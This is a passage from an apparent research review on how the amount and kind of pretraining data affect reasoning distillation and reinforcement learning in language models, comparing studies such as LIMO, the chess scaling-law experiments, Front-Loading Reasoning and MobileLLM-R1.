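Yu, Liang and colleagues call their explanation the behavioral hypothesis. It holds that in fine-tuning the student learns the teacher's procedure (splitting a problem up, chaining steps together, keeping a long derivation going) and applies it to knowledge the student already has.

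The experiment has limits. The teacher was competent, so many "flawed" traces contain only one slip. One solution to a long product of fractions, for example, starts the sequence one term too late but does everything else correctly. The students tolerated local errors, but there is no reason to expect them to learn as well from nonsense. Contamination also remains a concern for the older benchmarks. On AIME 2026, which is newer than all four students, those trained on flawed and correct traces again did equally well, but the average score was only about 5.5%, up from 1.3%. The students also had rich base models. According to *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), every Qwen3 model was trained on 36 trillion tokens. The results show that traces needn't supply knowledge to a student that already has plenty, but they don't show what happens when a student has less.

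Part of the gain may not be in reasoning. Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, trained the 7B Olmo 3 base model 128 times over on the same 400 traces. It beat a copy trained once on 51,200 traces by 12 to 26 points, depending on the benchmark. They too found that traces with wrong answers did no harm. Repetition helped partly because it taught the models to finish their answers. After one pass, they finished within the length limit in only 24% of attempts, compared with 89% after 32 passes. An unfinished answer gets no credit, even if the model knows how to solve the problem, so teaching it to finish looks like a large gain in ability.

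### Evidence that the traces matter

Ye and colleagues sorted solutions to 500 problems into five grades of quality. Students trained on the best grade beat those trained on the worst by about 15 points on AIME 2024 and 12 on MATH-500, which seems to conflict with the findings above. But the grades were based on how well a solution was organized, how fully it explained its steps and whether it checked its own work. The worst solutions just listed a few basic steps and lacked the behavior that Yu, Liang and colleagues think students learn. A trace with one arithmetic slip still has that behavior.

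A second LIMO result is harder to reconcile. Replacing 500 easy training problems with 500 from past AIME contests raised the AIME 2024 score by 16 points, to 51.5. Hard problems draw longer and more exploratory solutions, which may explain the gain. But past AIME problems also resemble the test, so the student may have learned some useful mathematics from them as well.

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, separated procedure from content more cleanly. They fine-tuned base models on 20,000 traces from Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers with +, −, × and ÷ to reach a target. The traces are full of trial, error and backtracking but contain almost no mathematics beyond arithmetic. The table compares AIME 2024 scores after fine-tuning on these traces and on an equally large set of ordinary mathematics traces.

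| Base model | Before | After Countdown traces | After mathematics traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 14.7 | 41.7 | 66.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 12.0 | 26.0 | 47.7 |
| InternLM2.5-20B | 1.7 | 2.3 | 16.7 |

Training on reasoning traces from a number game nearly tripled Qwen3-14B's score on a competition that also covers geometry, algebra and number theory. The same traces did not improve InternLM2.5-20B, an older but larger model from the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Ren and colleagues suggest that a model can reuse the game's procedures only if it has enough prior knowledge to apply them to. LIMO's comparison of base models points to the same conclusion, but its traces could have supplied the missing mathematics, which the game's traces could not.

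Still, mathematics traces beat traces from the arithmetic game by 24 points on Qwen3-14B. They may have taught some mathematics or shown methods that arithmetic puzzles don't require, so it is too strong to claim that traces only elicit what the base model already knows. A fair reading is that the base model's knowledge sets most of the limit and that the traces determine how much of that knowledge the student can use.

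### Small students and long traces

The number of parameters is a separate matter from the amount of pretraining text. Two models can read the same 18 trillion tokens and differ tenfold in size, and the smaller one may be unable to retain as much or to follow as long a chain of reasoning. (Its pretraining also takes a tenth of the compute, so size and compute remain tied even when the text is the same.)

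In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned ten student models on two sets of solutions to 7,500 problems, one with long reasoning traces and the other with short, direct working. The table gives average scores over five mathematics benchmarks.

| Student | Long traces | Short traces | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 14.8 | 19.5 | −4.7 |
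| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27.0 | 34.2 | −7.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.3 | 43.4 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.9 | 47.2 | +1.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 59.2 | 54.3 | +4.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 73.0 | 59.3 | +13.7 |

Llama students showed the same pattern: short traces worked better for the 1B and 3B models, and long traces worked better for the 8B and 70B models. Li and colleagues call this the small model learnability gap. The 3B Qwen student scored 45.9 when trained on a mix of one part long traces to four parts short ones, higher than with either kind alone.

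Knowledge explains some of the gap. When Li and colleagues repeated the test with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, which is the same size as the general 1.5B student but had much more mathematical training, the disadvantage of long traces shrank considerably. Yu, Liang and colleagues' results weakly support this too. Their 1.7B Qwen3 student scored 26.5 after short traces and 20.9 after long ones, while the 4B student did better with long ones (46.5 against 42.8). Long traces thus began to outperform short ones at a smaller model size than in Qwen2.5, which had trained on half as much text, though the teachers and problems were also different.

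Other small students have learned a lot from long traces. DeepSeek's 1.5B student scored 28.9 on AIME 2024, and Meta's MobileLLM-R1 models reason with fewer than a billion parameters. In *Scale or Reason?*, Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 base models on 1.3 million general examples. The same teacher answered each prompt twice, once with a reasoning trace and once without. On open-ended mathematics, traces raised the 1.5B student's score from 24.1 to 43.7 and the 3B student's from 39.9 to 55.4. Even the 0.5B student gained about 5 points.

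The number of examples probably explains the disagreement. DeepSeek used about 100 times as many as Li and colleagues, and Boizard and colleagues more than 170 times as many. Li and colleagues also made only two passes through their data. Ren and colleagues found that scores often fall early in training on long traces, while the student copies their length without their substance, and recover later, so a short run can end before the recovery. More passes alone aren't always enough. Ren and colleagues' 1.7B student gained little or nothing after eight passes through 20,000 traces. DeepSeek's student also started from a base model specialized in mathematics. So students smaller than 3B parameters can learn from long traces, but they seem to need either many more traces or a base model that already knows the subject well. There may still be a minimum size below 3B. On a dataset of 300,000 mathematics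 examples, traces lowered the score of Boizard and colleagues' 0.5B student from 14.5 to 9.2.

### Whether the compute is better spent on a larger student

Boizard and colleagues mainly compared training on reasoning traces with fine-tuning a larger model on short answers. Traces are 5 to 20 times as long as ordinary answers, so training on them takes more compute. At equal compute, the larger model trained on short answers usually performed better. On open-ended mathematics, for example, a 7B student trained on short answers roughly matched a 1.5B student trained on traces and took 1.6 times less compute to fine-tune. Traces were worth their compute only on open-ended tasks and only for students of 7B and above, although this conflicts with a passage in the paper stating that no reasoning student of any size matched a short-answer student of equal training compute. Where traces were worth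 their compute, making them 25–50% of the training data captured most of the benefit.

This comparison counts the compute for fine-tuning and using the model but not for pretraining, so it suits a developer who can download a base model of any size for free. Pretraining the 7B model took about 6 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP more than pretraining the 1.5B one. Fine-tuning the 1.5B student on all 1.3 million traces would take only about 1.2 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP, even if each trace were 10,000 tokens long. A developer who has to pretrain the base model would therefore need far less compute to reach that level of mathematics using the small student with long traces.

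### Why procedures transfer more cheaply than facts

The 800 traces in the revised LIMO dataset contain at most 13 million tokens, less than a millionth of Qwen2.5's pretraining text. They can't cover much of a subject, but they can teach a way of working because every trace demonstrates the same few habits: trying an approach, noticing a problem, going back, and checking the result. Each trace changes the student's parameters in a similar direction, and these changes add up. A fact, however, may appear in only one trace, and learning it does little to help the student learn the next one. Training on the traces repeatedly can make the student memorize the facts they contain, but it can't teach the student facts that are missing from them.

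Li and colleagues saw signs of this in the students' output. When they compared each student's word choices before and after fine-tuning, the tokens whose ranking changed most were mainly ones of style and expression, such as "wait", "But" and "Let".

Procedures also carry over between subjects. When Yu, Liang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base only on science questions, its mathematics average rose from 19.1 to 44.6, slightly more than it had with mathematics traces. Training on Ren and colleagues' mathematics traces raised Qwen3-14B's score on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, from 44.1 to 63.3. The traces taught it no biology or chemistry, so the extra correct answers must have come mostly from knowledge it had gained in pretraining but hadn't been using well.

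Some gains on such tests are smaller than they look. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing scores about 25%. Qwen3-4B-Base scored 16.2% before fine-tuning, which means it often failed to give a usable answer. After fine-tuning on correct mathematics traces, it scored 29.6%, not far above chance.

On knowledge-heavy tasks, a distilled student depends more on its base model than its mathematics scores suggest. A student can sometimes work out a forgotten formula, but it can't deduce which enzyme a drug inhibits if it never learned that. DeepSeek's 1.5B student beat GPT-4o at competition mathematics but fell well short of it on GPQA Diamond. A developer who wants a small model to reason about chemistry or biology must teach it the facts during pretraining or mid-training, or give it documents to consult while it works.

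## Experiments that vary the pretraining

The LIMO experiment compared two base models that differed in many ways. A cleaner test is to pretrain several models that differ only in the amount or kind of text they are trained on, and then give them all the same post-training. If post-training fails below some threshold of pretraining, a cap on training compute below that threshold would stop developers from making useful reasoning models. If performance instead rises steadily with pretraining, a cap would only make the models weaker.

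Pretraining many 7B models is expensive, so most of these experiments use models of about a billion parameters or fewer. Most also use reinforcement learning or short worked solutions for post-training instead of long reasoning traces.

### Chess models as a cheap substitute

In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) used chess to make the experiment feasible. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on games people had played on the website Lichess, with each move written as four tokens. The runs used 11 compute budgets, from 6.5 × 10<sup>16</sup> to 6.5 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP, and between about 200 million and 52 billion tokens.

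Shen and colleagues first trained the models to imitate reasoning traces for 33,000 chess puzzles. To make each trace, one of the pretrained models played out several possible continuations, and the researchers joined them into a written search that ended with the best line. The models then trained with reinforcement learning on other puzzles, receiving a reward only if every move was correct. The researchers ran this second stage from 36 pretrained models in four sizes, from 20 million to 680 million parameters.

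At every size tested, more pretraining compute led to a higher puzzle score after fine-tuning on the traces, over the whole range of compute. Across the 36 models, the correlation between rank on pretraining loss (the average prediction error on games the model had not seen) and rank on puzzle score was −0.93. The weaker models did not catch up even though fine-tuning covered about 300 million tokens, counting padding, which is more than the shortest pretraining runs.

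The fine-tuned scores are less reliable than their ranking. Models trained to imitate traces also had to guess the opponent's replies, which is partly why they scored lower on a single try than models trained on the answers alone. The team also failed to apply an intended adjustment for longer sequences during fine-tuning, which lowered the scores, especially for small models.

### The joint scaling law

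Shen and colleagues combined their reinforcement learning results in one formula. With N for parameters and D for pretraining tokens, as in the 6ND rule, it is

$$R = f\big(L(N,D)\big) + g(N,D)\,\big(\log_{10} C_{\mathrm{RL}} - \log_{10} C_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

R is the share of medium- to high-difficulty puzzles that the model solves on one try. C<sub>RL</sub> is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, and C<sub>ref</sub> is a fixed reference amount, 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP. When C<sub>RL</sub> equals C<sub>ref</sub>, the bracket is zero and only the first term remains.

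The first term, f, is therefore the score after 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP of reinforcement learning. It depends on pretraining only through the loss L:

$$f(L) \approx 0.031 + 130\, e^{-12.85 L}$$

Apart from the small constant, f doubles each time the loss falls by 0.054. A model with a loss of 0.60 would score about 9%, and one with a loss of 0.50 about 24%.

The loss depends on model size and training data:

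$$L(N,D) = 0.412 + \frac{A}{N^{0.40}} + \frac{B}{D^{0.68}}$$

Here 0.412 is the error that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, since nobody can predict human moves perfectly. A and B are fitted constants. More parameters shrink the middle term, and more tokens shrink the last one.

The function g is the gain from each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute:

$$g(N,D) = a + b \log_{10} D + c \log_{10} N$$

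When Shen and colleagues refitted the law with one model size left out at a time, b was between 0.016 and 0.019 and c was between 0.004 and 0.014. Ten times as many pretraining tokens therefore adds about 1.7 percentage points to the gain from each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning, so well-pretrained models improve faster as well as starting higher.

More reinforcement learning can't fully make up for weak pretraining either. The 20-million-parameter models trained long enough to approach a plateau, and their estimated ceilings ranged from 12% to 47%. Models with lower pretraining loss had higher ceilings. The best split of a fixed compute budget still gave most of it to pretraining. According to the fitted law, the share for reinforcement learning should rise from about 20% to 28% as the budget and model size grow.

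These results favor a gradual dependence on pretraining over a threshold. The law predicted the scores of runs left out of the fit to within about 2 percentage points, or 5 points for the largest models when none of them were in the fit. But Shen and colleagues excluded undertrained models with a loss of 1.0 or more when they fitted the formula for L, so the law is least reliable for the weakest models, where a threshold would most likely appear.

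The chess numbers also don't apply to language. Chess models need no world knowledge, have a vocabulary of only 81 tokens, and gain more from extra data. Cutting training tokens tenfold multiplies the data term of the loss by 4.8 in chess, but by only about 1.9 in language, using the exponent of 0.28 that Shen and colleagues quote.

### The same test in mathematics

Shen and colleagues tested whether the pattern extends to text by pretraining a 1-billion-parameter language model on 200 billion tokens, 70% of them from mathematical web pages. They branched off 14 versions at points from 10 billion to 200 billion tokens into the run. By the 6ND rule, pretraining took 6 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP for the shortest version and 1.2 × 10<sup>21</sup> for the longest. Each version then went through a short final phase in which the parameter updates shrank to zero, as at the end of a normal training run.

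Every version was trained on the same 859,490 worked solutions, then with reinforcement learning on about 25,000 problems. The results resembled those in chess. Lower pretraining loss predicted a higher score after reinforcement learning, and the gain from each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute grew roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of pretraining tokens.

This experiment is closer to distillation than the chess one, but its solutions averaged only about 535 tokens, a tenth of the average in DeepSeek's dataset. The main results are also for models that had gone through both stages of post-training, so they don't isolate the effect of imitation. The longest pretraining run used less than 1% of the pretraining compute of Qwen2.5-1.5B, the general model behind DeepSeek's smallest student.

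### Reinforcement learning after 4 billion tokens

Reinforcement learning might need more pretraining than imitation, because it depends on the model sometimes succeeding. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) tested how early it can begin. They pretrained a 1B model on 50 billion tokens, a fifth of them mathematics, and saved copies along the way. They then post-trained these copies with reinforcement learning, fine-tuning on written solutions, or both in sequence.

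After 4 billion tokens of pretraining (2.4 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP), a fifth of the compute-optimal amount for a model of this size, reinforcement learning raised the model's GSM8K score from about 2% to 18%. By 10 billion tokens, reinforcement learning alone did about as well as fine-tuning on one solution per problem followed by reinforcement learning.

However, the early result did not always hold. For some copies saved between 4 and 10 billion tokens, runs succeeded or failed depending on the random seed, which controls the chance elements of a run, and Bansal and colleagues report the successful runs. In an unsuccessful run from the 4-billion-token copy, the training reward looked almost the same as in a successful one, but the model had learned to format its answers properly without getting many more of them right.

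The method they used, GRPO, helps explain why. The model attempts each problem several times, and the training program compares the reward r<sub>i</sub> for each attempt with the average for the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

A positive A<sub>i</sub> makes similar attempts more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely. If every attempt fails in the same way, all the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from that problem. Bansal and colleagues used 32 attempts per problem. With a 2% chance of success on each, at least one attempt succeeds 48% of the time. With a 0.1% chance, this happens only 3% of the time, so useful feedback becomes scarce. Reinforcement learning can therefore fail when the base model is very weak, even though the underlying ability grows gradually. Imitation avoids this because the teacher supplies a solution to every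 question.

Starting reinforcement learning early saves pretraining compute but doesn't necessarily save compute overall, because the low pretraining figure leaves out the reinforcement learning itself. The grade-school training set has about 80,000 examples, so ten passes with 32 attempts each would produce roughly 26 million attempts. If an attempt and its question averaged 200 tokens, reinforcement learning would have taken about 5 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP, twice as much as pretraining on 4 billion tokens. This uses Shen and colleagues' estimate of 10N operations per token for generating attempts and learning from them.

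### Harder problems and targeted data

Reinforcement learning alone worked less well on the harder MATH benchmark. It still improved the model before 20 billion tokens of pretraining, but throughout pretraining it scored lower than fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. Bansal and colleagues tried two remedies, each with a new model pretrained from scratch.

A 4B model trained on the same 50 billion tokens as the 1B model scored higher before and after reinforcement learning, but its gain was no larger. Another 1B model had about 10 billion extra tokens of mathematics and reasoning mixed into its pretraining. Its gains were much larger, and reinforcement learning alone now matched fine-tuning on MATH.

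Training on the extra data took only 6 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP, while the larger model took 9 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP more than the original, which is 15 times as much added compute. Ranking these models by total compute alone would give the wrong order for how much they gain from post-training. But the extra data included more than a billion tokens of solutions to MATH-style problems, so some of the benefit may be specific to the test.

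### Reasoning data during pretraining

Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025), in *Front-Loading Reasoning*, ran an experiment much closer to the distillation of full-size students. They pretrained four 8B models on a trillion tokens each, which takes about 4.8 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP per model. One was trained only on general text, including mathematics and code. For the other three, questions with worked answers made up a fifth of the pretraining data.

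One of these three received the 1.2 million traces from the OpenThoughts project, which averaged more than 10,000 tokens each. Another received a varied set of 336 billion tokens with much shorter answers, and the third received both. All four models then had supervised fine-tuning on the OpenThoughts traces. The table gives their scores after this fine-tuning.

| Reasoning data in pretraining | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
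|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.2 | 69.9 | 8.1 |
| Long traces | 86.6 | 79.1 | 18.3 |
| Varied short answers | 91.1 | 87.5 | 35.2 |
| Both | 92.8 | 90.9 | 41.9 |

These models had the same number of parameters and pretraining tokens and the same fine-tuning, yet their AIME scores differed by a factor of five. Any minimum for pretraining compute must therefore depend heavily on the data. The model trained only on long traces may have done worse than the one with varied answers because of repetition, since 200 billion tokens is about 17 times the length of the OpenThoughts set.

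Akter and colleagues then tested whether more fine-tuning could replace reasoning data in pretraining. They doubled the fine-tuning data for the model pretrained only on general text. Its average score across mathematics, science, code and instruction-following rose to 34.0, below the 37.3 of the weakest model pretrained with reasoning data. They conclude that fine-tuning can't make up for a lack of reasoning data in pretraining.

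The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it sounds. About three quarters of the remaining gap came from code. In science the model with doubled fine-tuning was slightly ahead, and in mathematics it was only 2.5 points behind. The amounts of reasoning data were also unequal. Fine-tuning used 4.8 million examples, or roughly 48 billion tokens, so doubling it added another 48 billion, while the other models' pretraining included about 200 billion tokens of reasoning data.

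The gap to the best model is harder to close. The best model averaged 64.7 in mathematics, compared with 48.1 for the model with doubled fine-tuning and 42.8 for the same model with the normal amount. If every further doubling added another 5 points, which is optimistic, catching up would take about three more doublings. More fine-tuning might eventually make up for the missing pretraining data, but it would then use about 3.7 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, more than three quarters of the compute for pretraining.

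Reinforcement learning didn't close the gap either. It raised the AIME 2024 score of the general-text model from 8.1 to 12.3 and that of the best model from 41.9 to 45.2. Across the eight tests that Akter and colleagues used after reinforcement learning, the average gap fell from 20.8 points before that stage to 18.7 after it, although they describe the advantage as growing at each stage.

Comparing their best 8B model with OpenThinker3-7B gives a rough idea of what more pretraining adds. OpenThinker3-7B scored 69.0 on AIME 2024 after five passes over the same traces, while their model scored 41.9 after the equivalent of four. OpenThinker3-7B's base model took about 16 times as much compute to pretrain, but the two models also differed in design, data and earlier post-training, so the 27-point difference can't all be due to compute.

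### Diminishing returns

Most studies so far have found that more pretraining helps, but that each additional token helps less. In *EvoLM*, Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) trained more than 100 models, mainly with 1B and 4B parameters, in up to four stages: general pretraining, further pretraining on mathematics, fine-tuning on short solutions, and reinforcement learning. General pretraining used up to 320 billion tokens of educational web text.

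General pretraining beyond 80 to 160 tokens per parameter helped the 1B models little. After the later pretraining and fine-tuning, a model with 20 billion tokens of general pretraining got about 8% of mathematics problems right, judged by its most common answer out of 16. A model with 80 billion tokens got 15%. Going to 320 billion tokens quadrupled the pretraining compute, to 1.9 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP, but raised the score only to 17%. Reinforcement learning raised the scores, but they leveled off at the same amount of general pretraining.

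The plateau didn't hold for a larger model. When Qi and colleagues trained a 4B model on 80 billion tokens, it got 11.3% of the problems right on one try, slightly less than the 1B model. With 160 billion tokens, the 4B model got 22.0%, while the 1B model got 12.8%. The 4B model's jump is the nearest thing to a threshold in the study, but two points aren't enough to distinguish a threshold from a steep part of a smooth curve.

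The kind of data mattered here too. Qi and colleagues took a 1B model pretrained on 160 billion tokens of general text, fine-tuned one copy directly, and pretrained other copies on 50 billion more tokens before fine-tuning them. The copy with no extra pretraining scored 6.0% on a cleaned-up version of GSM8K. The best of the others, whose extra tokens were 42 billion of mathematics and 8 billion of general text, scored 21.0%. Its extra pretraining took about 3 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP and improved mathematics scores far more than much larger amounts of general text did. Without the extra mathematics data, reinforcement learning sometimes made the fine-tuned model worse.

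Shen and colleagues offer a simple explanation for the plateau. If the score after post-training follows pretraining loss, and that loss falls more slowly as pretraining continues, then the gain in score from further pretraining must shrink too. This explanation does not assume any conflict between pretraining and post-training.

Qi and colleagues also found that an intermediate copy of a long run can perform worse than a model from a complete run on the same number of tokens. They compared a model from a complete 40-billion-token run with a copy saved after 40 billion tokens of a 160-billion-token run. After the same fine-tuning, the model from the complete run solved 18.0% of the easiest MATH problems at least once in 16 tries, and the intermediate copy solved 9.4%. The updates in the longer run hadn't yet shrunk as they do at the end of training. Bansal and colleagues used intermediate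 copies of this kind, so their early results may understate what a model trained for only 4 billion tokens could do. Shen and colleagues avoided most of this problem by adding a final phase to each branch of their mathematics model.

### When more pretraining makes fine-tuning worse

In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) report a case in which more pretraining did harm. OLMo-1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, improved steadily as a base model up to 3 trillion tokens. But after instruction tuning, the 3-trillion-token version scored up to 3% lower than one saved after 2.3 trillion, and on several standard tests it scored about the same as one saved after 1.5 trillion. The extra 700 billion tokens took about 4 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP.

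The paper's explanation is that long pretraining makes a model's parameters more sensitive to change. In controlled experiments on models with 15 million to 90 million parameters, adding random noise of a fixed strength to the parameters damaged predictions more when the model had trained on more tokens. Fine-tuning also changes the parameters, so it can destroy some of what the model learned earlier. Once this damage grows faster than the base model improves, more pretraining lowers the score after fine-tuning.

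The effect depends on very long pretraining for the model's size, large parameter changes in fine-tuning, and a difference between the fine-tuning task and the pretraining text. Smaller updates reduce the damage, but sometimes the model learns the new task less well. In the small models, fine-tuning on grade-school mathematics eventually did more damage to general text prediction as pretraining grew longer, even with the size of the updates tuned for each task. But performance on the fine-tuning task itself declined only for two classification tasks, not for mathematics.

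Springer and colleagues did not see the decline in 7B models trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. In OLMo-1B, it began at about 2,500 tokens per parameter, roughly the ratio for Qwen2.5-7B. The ratio for Qwen2.5-1.5B is 12,000, yet DeepSeek's 1.5B student, built on the mathematical version of that model, still did well at competition mathematics. Heavy pretraining therefore doesn't prevent successful distillation, though less pretraining might have produced a better student. Springer and colleagues did not test long reasoning traces or reinforcement learning.

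### Whether there is a threshold

The five studies cover very different amounts of compute. The table gives the approximate pretraining compute of the models that were post-trained, excluding any later pretraining on mathematics.

| Study | Model size | Pretraining compute (FLOP) | Post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues, chess | 20M–680M | 6.5 × 10<sup>16</sup> – 6.5 × 10<sup>19</sup> | Traces, then reinforcement learning |
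| Shen and colleagues, mathematics | 1B | 6 × 10<sup>19</sup> – 1.2 × 10<sup>21</sup> | Short solutions, then reinforcement learning |
| Bansal and colleagues | 1B and 4B | 2.4 × 10<sup>19</sup> – 1.2 × 10<sup>21</sup> | Short solutions, reinforcement learning, or both |
| Qi and colleagues | 1B and 4B | 1.2 × 10<sup>20</sup> – 3.8 × 10<sup>21</sup> | Short solutions, with or without reinforcement learning |
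| Akter and colleagues | 8B | 4.8 × 10<sup>22</sup> | Long traces, then reinforcement learning |
| Springer and colleagues | 1B and 7B | Up to 1.8 × 10<sup>22</sup> (1B) and 1.3 × 10<sup>23</sup> (7B) | Instruction and image tuning |

None of these experiments found a fixed amount of pretraining below which imitation stops working. Performance mostly rises with pretraining, quickly at first and then more slowly, and depends strongly on the data. Bansal and colleagues mention theoretical work arguing that a base model needs some minimum ability before reinforcement learning can help. In their own results, any such minimum is very low for grade-school problems and higher for competition problems.

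A gradual improvement can still look like a threshold on a hard test. Suppose that a solution needs 20 correct steps and that the model gets each one right independently with the same probability. At 80% per step, it completes about 1% of solutions. At 90% it completes 12%, at 95% it completes 36%, and at 99% it completes 82%. Scores on a test such as AIME would barely rise while per-step accuracy improved from 50% to 80%, then would rise rapidly. Akter and colleagues' general-text model fit this pattern after fine-tuning, scoring 81.2 on GSM8K and 8.1 on AIME 2024, so whether its pretraining seems sufficient depends on the test.

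The compute a distilled model needs can therefore only be stated for a particular task and score. With one kind of training data, a training cap could put competition mathematics out of reach while leaving grade-school mathematics easy. Better data could then bring competition mathematics back within reach.

These experiments also differ from the case of most interest, which is distillation into 7B to 32B students. Only Akter and colleagues fine-tuned on long traces from a strong teacher, and they varied the content of pretraining but not the amount. The studies that varied the amount of general pretraining before teaching mathematics used at most 3.8 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP, about 200 times less than Qwen2.5-7B and 900 times less than Qwen2.5-32B. Larger models make better use of long traces than small ones, so the benefit of extra pretraining could be greater at 7B or 32B than these curves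 suggest.

The missing experiment is to pretrain several 7B models on different amounts of the same text, then fine-tune them all on the same long reasoning traces. Pretraining four models on 1, 2, 4 and 8 trillion tokens would take about 6.3 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP in total, which is less than Qwen2.5-7B took. At 41% utilisation and $2 per H100-hour, it would cost roughly $900,000.

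## How far the pretraining requirement can be reduced

No experiment has found a fixed minimum for pretraining compute, so the best guide to how far it can be reduced is the reasoning models trained from random parameters with the least compute. Several used far less than the Qwen models, mainly because their developers chose the training text more carefully or had other models write it.

### MobileLLM-R1

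Zhao, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *MobileLLM-R1*, challenge the assumption that small reasoning models need tens of trillions of tokens. Their team at Meta trained models with 140 million, 360 million and 950 million parameters on about 4.2 trillion tokens each. For the largest, the 6ND rule gives

$$6 \times (9.5 \times 10^{8}) \times (4.2 \times 10^{12}) \approx 2.4 \times 10^{22}\ \text{FLOP}$$

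This is about 3% of the compute for Qwen2.5-7B. After fine-tuning, the 950M model scored 74.0 on MATH-500 and 15.5 on AIME 2024, averaged over 64 runs.

The training text came from public datasets with about 2 trillion distinct tokens. To find out which datasets were useful, the team filtered each one down to about 10,000 examples rich in reasoning and grouped these into test collections for code, mathematics and general knowledge. It then trained models, each on all the datasets but one, and measured how much worse they predicted each collection. Leaving out FineWeb-Edu, a large set of educational web pages, worsened predictions the most in all three areas. Program code helped with mathematics more than mathematical web pages helped with code.

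To set the proportions, Zhao and colleagues estimated how much training on a given example x<sub>i</sub> would improve predictions on a test example. The estimate depends on the product

$$\nabla L(x_{\text{test}})^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla L(x_i)$$

where ∇L is the gradient, the direction in which changing the parameters raises the error fastest, and H describes how the gradient itself changes. The product is large when a parameter change that reduces the error on x<sub>i</sub> also reduces it on the test example. Datasets with more helpful examples received a larger share of the training budget. One set of mathematical web pages, OpenWebMath, rose from 7% of the first half of pretraining to 23% of the second. It has only 12.6 billion tokens, so the model read it nearly 50 times, but read FineWeb-Edu less than twice.

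Choosing the data took about 6,800 GPU-hours, or 15% of the total for data selection and training. A developer who copies the published proportions can skip this step.

During mid-training on 200 billion tokens, the team discarded examples that no longer helped. The student also learned to match the probabilities that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct assigned to every possible next token, which is a form of distillation. Running this teacher took about 3.2 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP, nearly three times as much as training the student on the same tokens. Including the teacher's compute raises the total to about 2.7 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP.

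Zhao and colleagues call their data selection method benchmark-free, but about 1% of the data in the second half of mid-training consisted of training questions from GSM8K and other benchmarks. These prepared the model for the format and subject matter of the tests, although they did not include the test questions themselves.

### The comparison with Qwen3

The paper emphasizes that 4.2 trillion tokens is only 11.7% of the 36 trillion used for Qwen3. The model it compares with, Qwen3-0.6B, is smaller, however, so the difference in compute is less dramatic:

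$$\frac{(949 \times 10^{6}) \times (4.2 \times 10^{12})}{(596 \times 10^{6}) \times (36 \times 10^{12})} \approx 0.186$$

MobileLLM-R1-950M used between 18% and 19% of Qwen3-0.6B's pretraining compute, or about 21% if the Llama teacher is included. That is a large reduction, about fivefold.

The two finished models are about equally good at competition mathematics. Meta's MobileLLM-R1-950M scored 15.5 on AIME 2024 and 16.3 on AIME 2025, while Qwen3-0.6B scored 11.3 and 17.0. MobileLLM-R1-950M was better at programming, with 19.9 against 14.9 on LiveCodeBench, but worse on GSM8K, with 67.5 against 79.2. Its base model also scored lower on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, with 47.4 against 52.4 for Qwen3-0.6B's base model. Random guessing scores about 25 on that test.

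### Identical reasoning data on different small models

To test whether better fine-tuning data explained MobileLLM-R1's results, Zhao and colleagues trained several small models for one pass on the same 6.2 million reasoning examples in mathematics, science and code. The table gives the models' scores after this training.

| Model | Parameters | MATH | GSM8K | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
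| SmolLM2-135M | 135M | 3.2 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| MobileLLM-R1-140M | 140M | 4.8 | 3.7 | 1.1 |
| SmolLM2-360M | 362M | 5.2 | 7.4 | 3.4 |
| MobileLLM-R1-360M | 359M | 19.2 | 23.8 | 4.0 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 1.71B | 41.4 | 50.5 | 7.4 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 1.48B | 53.0 | 58.8 | 11.4 |
| MobileLLM-R1-950M | 949M | 57.8 | 68.5 | 13.7 |

The 950M model beat two models more than 1.5 times its size. All three were trained on the same reasoning data, so that data doesn't explain the advantage. The most likely cause is the choice of pretraining text, but the models also differ in design and earlier instruction tuning, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining text.

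The smallest models gained almost nothing useful from millions of reasoning examples. Size made a large difference even within the MobileLLM-R1 family, whose models were pretrained on the same data. After all four passes of reasoning fine-tuning, the 140M model solved 6.2% of the competition problems in MATH-500, the 360M model 28.4% and the 950M model 74.0%. Their pretraining took about 3.5 × 10<sup>21</sup>, 9.1 × 10<sup>21</sup> and 2.4 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, so the increase from 28.4% to 74.0% came with about 2.6 times as much compute.

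Fine-tuning also takes a larger share of total compute when pretraining is this small. If the 6.2 million examples were as long as DeepSeek's, four passes over them would have taken about 7.6 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP. Pretraining would then have used about 30 times as much compute as fine-tuning, compared with at least 1,500 times as much for DeepSeek's 7B student.

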